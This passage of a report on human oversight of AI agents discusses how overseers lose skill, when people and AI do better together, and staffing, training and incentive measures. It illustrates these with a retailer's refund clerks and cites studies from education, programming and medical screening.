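Longer studies outside the workplace fit this pattern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. Their homework scores rose after they adopted AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell. The paper also cites a randomised experiment in school mathematics in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unassisted scores, but a tutor that guided them largely avoided the harm.

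None of this proves that AI is eroding skills across the economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. Experiments can test this, but only in small groups over short periods.

### When do a person and an AI do better together?

Keeping overseers skilled is only worthwhile if they improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse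 for making decisions than for creating content. The experiments predate today's agents.

The refund example helps to explain this pattern. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share e of cases. The clerk rejects a share h of the wrong refunds and a share f of the correct ones. The clerk raises the number of right decisions only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

The selective clerk from the previous section stops 75% of wrong refunds and rejects 2% of correct ones. In 2,000 refunds, the agent alone would make 20 mistakes, while the agent and clerk together make 45, of which 40 are correct refunds that the clerk rejected. If the agent were wrong 10% of the time, the same clerk would cut the mistakes from 200 to 86.

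The clerk may still be worth having in the first case, because a customer can appeal a refusal while the retailer may never recover a wrong payment. A second clerk could check the 55 rejections before customers hear about them. But as an agent improves, the retailer needs a more accurate clerk for the two together to do better than the agent alone.

Most studies of agents don't compare the person alone, the agent alone and the two together. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes close, but it compared people with an automated check rather than with the agent. Adding a person to the check barely increased the number of dangerous commands caught, and couldn't have reduced it because either could block a command. If the person could have overruled the check, more dangerous commands might have got through.

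Medicine has stronger evidence, with mixed results. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. Doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. In a trial of difficult written cases, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps when people can easily check its output. A doctor can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a note from the AI that the customer sent no photograph would help a claims clerk more than a statement that the claim seems fair.

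People can also become less alert to what the AI leaves out. When ten British breast-screening readers examined images in which the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, but the same could happen to a refund clerk when the agent raises no concern.

Skill seems to protect people from bad advice, but only partly. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists received suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from about 82% to 46% in the most experienced group. Preserving expertise therefore has some value for oversight, even when expertise can't make a person reliable.

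### Staffing and training

IMDA recommends training employees to oversee agents while maintaining their "tradecraft and foundational skills". Version 1.5 of its framework also explains how losing tradecraft can threaten business continuity. Mitchell and colleagues list specific measures, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect, and nobody seems to have tested the whole set on people overseeing agents for several years.

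The most obvious measure is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The retailer's clerks could spend an hour a week deciding about 20 closed cases without the agent's proposal, and then see the right answers. Without those answers, they would get little practice in recognising mistakes. The Polish study suggests that regular work without AI may not be enough on its own, because its doctors still did many examinations without AI and detection fell in those examinations.

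Unassisted work also lets an employer see who has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) is a study of 10,419 competitive programmers. It argues that two people can produce the same work with AI even though one has learned from using it and the other has only used it in place of practice. Contests that prohibit AI seem to distinguish between them, and an occasional unassisted test could do the same for clerks.

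Limits on session length have better support. Older vigilance experiments support them, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. However, a clerk who opens a new case every three minutes has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit doesn't directly apply. At that pace, fifty large refunds take two and a half hours. The retailer could compare how many planted errors its clerks catch early and late in a shift, and use the results to set the limit.

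Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with and without AI. It should reduce boredom and spread knowledge, but it can leave each person with too little experience. Over 20 working days, about 20 of the retailer's large refunds are wrong. One clerk who checked every large refund would see all of these errors, but ten clerks who shared the work would see only about two each. A retailer that rotates its clerks widely needs to give them extra practice cases.

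Entry-level jobs are where employers can most easily lose a skill without noticing. Most junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because the AI answered those questions. Some juniors set their own rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand, but an employer can't count on everyone doing so.

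The retailer could have each new clerk decide 500 closed cases before approving any of the agent's work. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours, or less than four shifts. That is a small loss of time compared with having nobody who can judge a refund once the older clerks have left. The colonoscopy results suggest that newcomers can also use AI while they learn, but the AI should probably point them to evidence and leave the decision to them.

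Training people about AI does not replace knowledge of the work itself. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from being misled.

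To prevent accidents, overseers also need the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager first or being punished for a false alarm. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched it to manual control, which suggests that people value being able to use their skills. She also cites a preliminary study in which operators with more control reported less stress and a greater sense of achievement. Neither example shows that authority prevents accidents.

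Finally, the person who approves an action shouldn't gain from the approval. Many agents ask their own users for permission, so a deployer can separate the two roles only by having a second person approve risky actions. At the retailer, the clerk shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on quick refunds, or to a fraud team judged by how many refunds it refuses. Mitchell and colleagues base this advice on how incentives work, not on trials with agents. They would also remove output targets and reward careful oversight. Rewarding careful oversight is harder to do fairly, because a clerk who stops no refunds may have received no bad ones.

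### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These points show that overseeing agents is harder than judging search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved after they saw their results, though previous experience with agents didn't measurably help them.

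Adaptation may therefore depend on feedback, which ordinary approval work rarely provides. A clerk who approves a wrong refund usually never hears about it.

People may also adapt by doing different work. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported doing less of many activities around coding when they used AI, such as stepping through code with a debugger or learning new languages. They reported little difference in writing and fixing code. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) treats people's ability to vary how they work as an asset that most safety measures depend on, which is a reason not to reduce a clerk's job to pressing one of two buttons.

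Better tools can help, but they cannot remove a conflict of interest or give a clerk more time. Others expect tools to solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. The fuller approval requests that Hossain and colleagues tested helped people refuse unsafe actions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on how people were using an AI assistant reduced their reliance on it for answers, but we don't yet know whether this can make them better than people who never had AI. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment still understood less, even though they already had edit reviews and summaries.

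The third objection is that more reliable agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown agents can become reliable enough, and that some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve many different people. For routine approvals, though, the objection is partly right. If the refund agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, a clerk who caught every wrong large refund would save €8 an hour instead of €80. The retailer would then do better to stop checking every large refund and rely on alarms, caps and samples.

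A company with a reliable refund agent would still need people who understand refunds. An agent that rarely makes small mistakes can still fail badly after an update, and someone then has to find the cause, work out which customers lost money and keep refunds going. When an agent is reliable, people have less need to check each action, but they also get less practice at taking over, as Bainbridge warned.

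Several observations would help to settle these disagreements:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing agents erodes skill | After a year, staff assigned at random to oversee agents do worse unaided than colleagues who kept doing the work | Both groups do equally well |
| People will adapt | With experience, overseers catch a growing share of unfamiliar errors | The share stays low or falls, even with feedback |
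| Better tools will suffice | With the new tool, people who never did the work catch as many errors as experts | Experts still catch far more |
| More reliable agents need less oversight | Serious failures become rarer along with small ones, and recovery stays quick | Serious failures persist, and staff take longer to recover from them |

The retailer can test its own clerks without the agent every year to see whether their skill is declining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65% in the share of wrong refunds they catch, it needs about 330 wrong refunds in each test. Each of ten clerks could decide 33 of them, mixed with 33 correct ones, in a little over three hours. The cases should be new each year, so that clerks can't do well from memory, but equally difficult.
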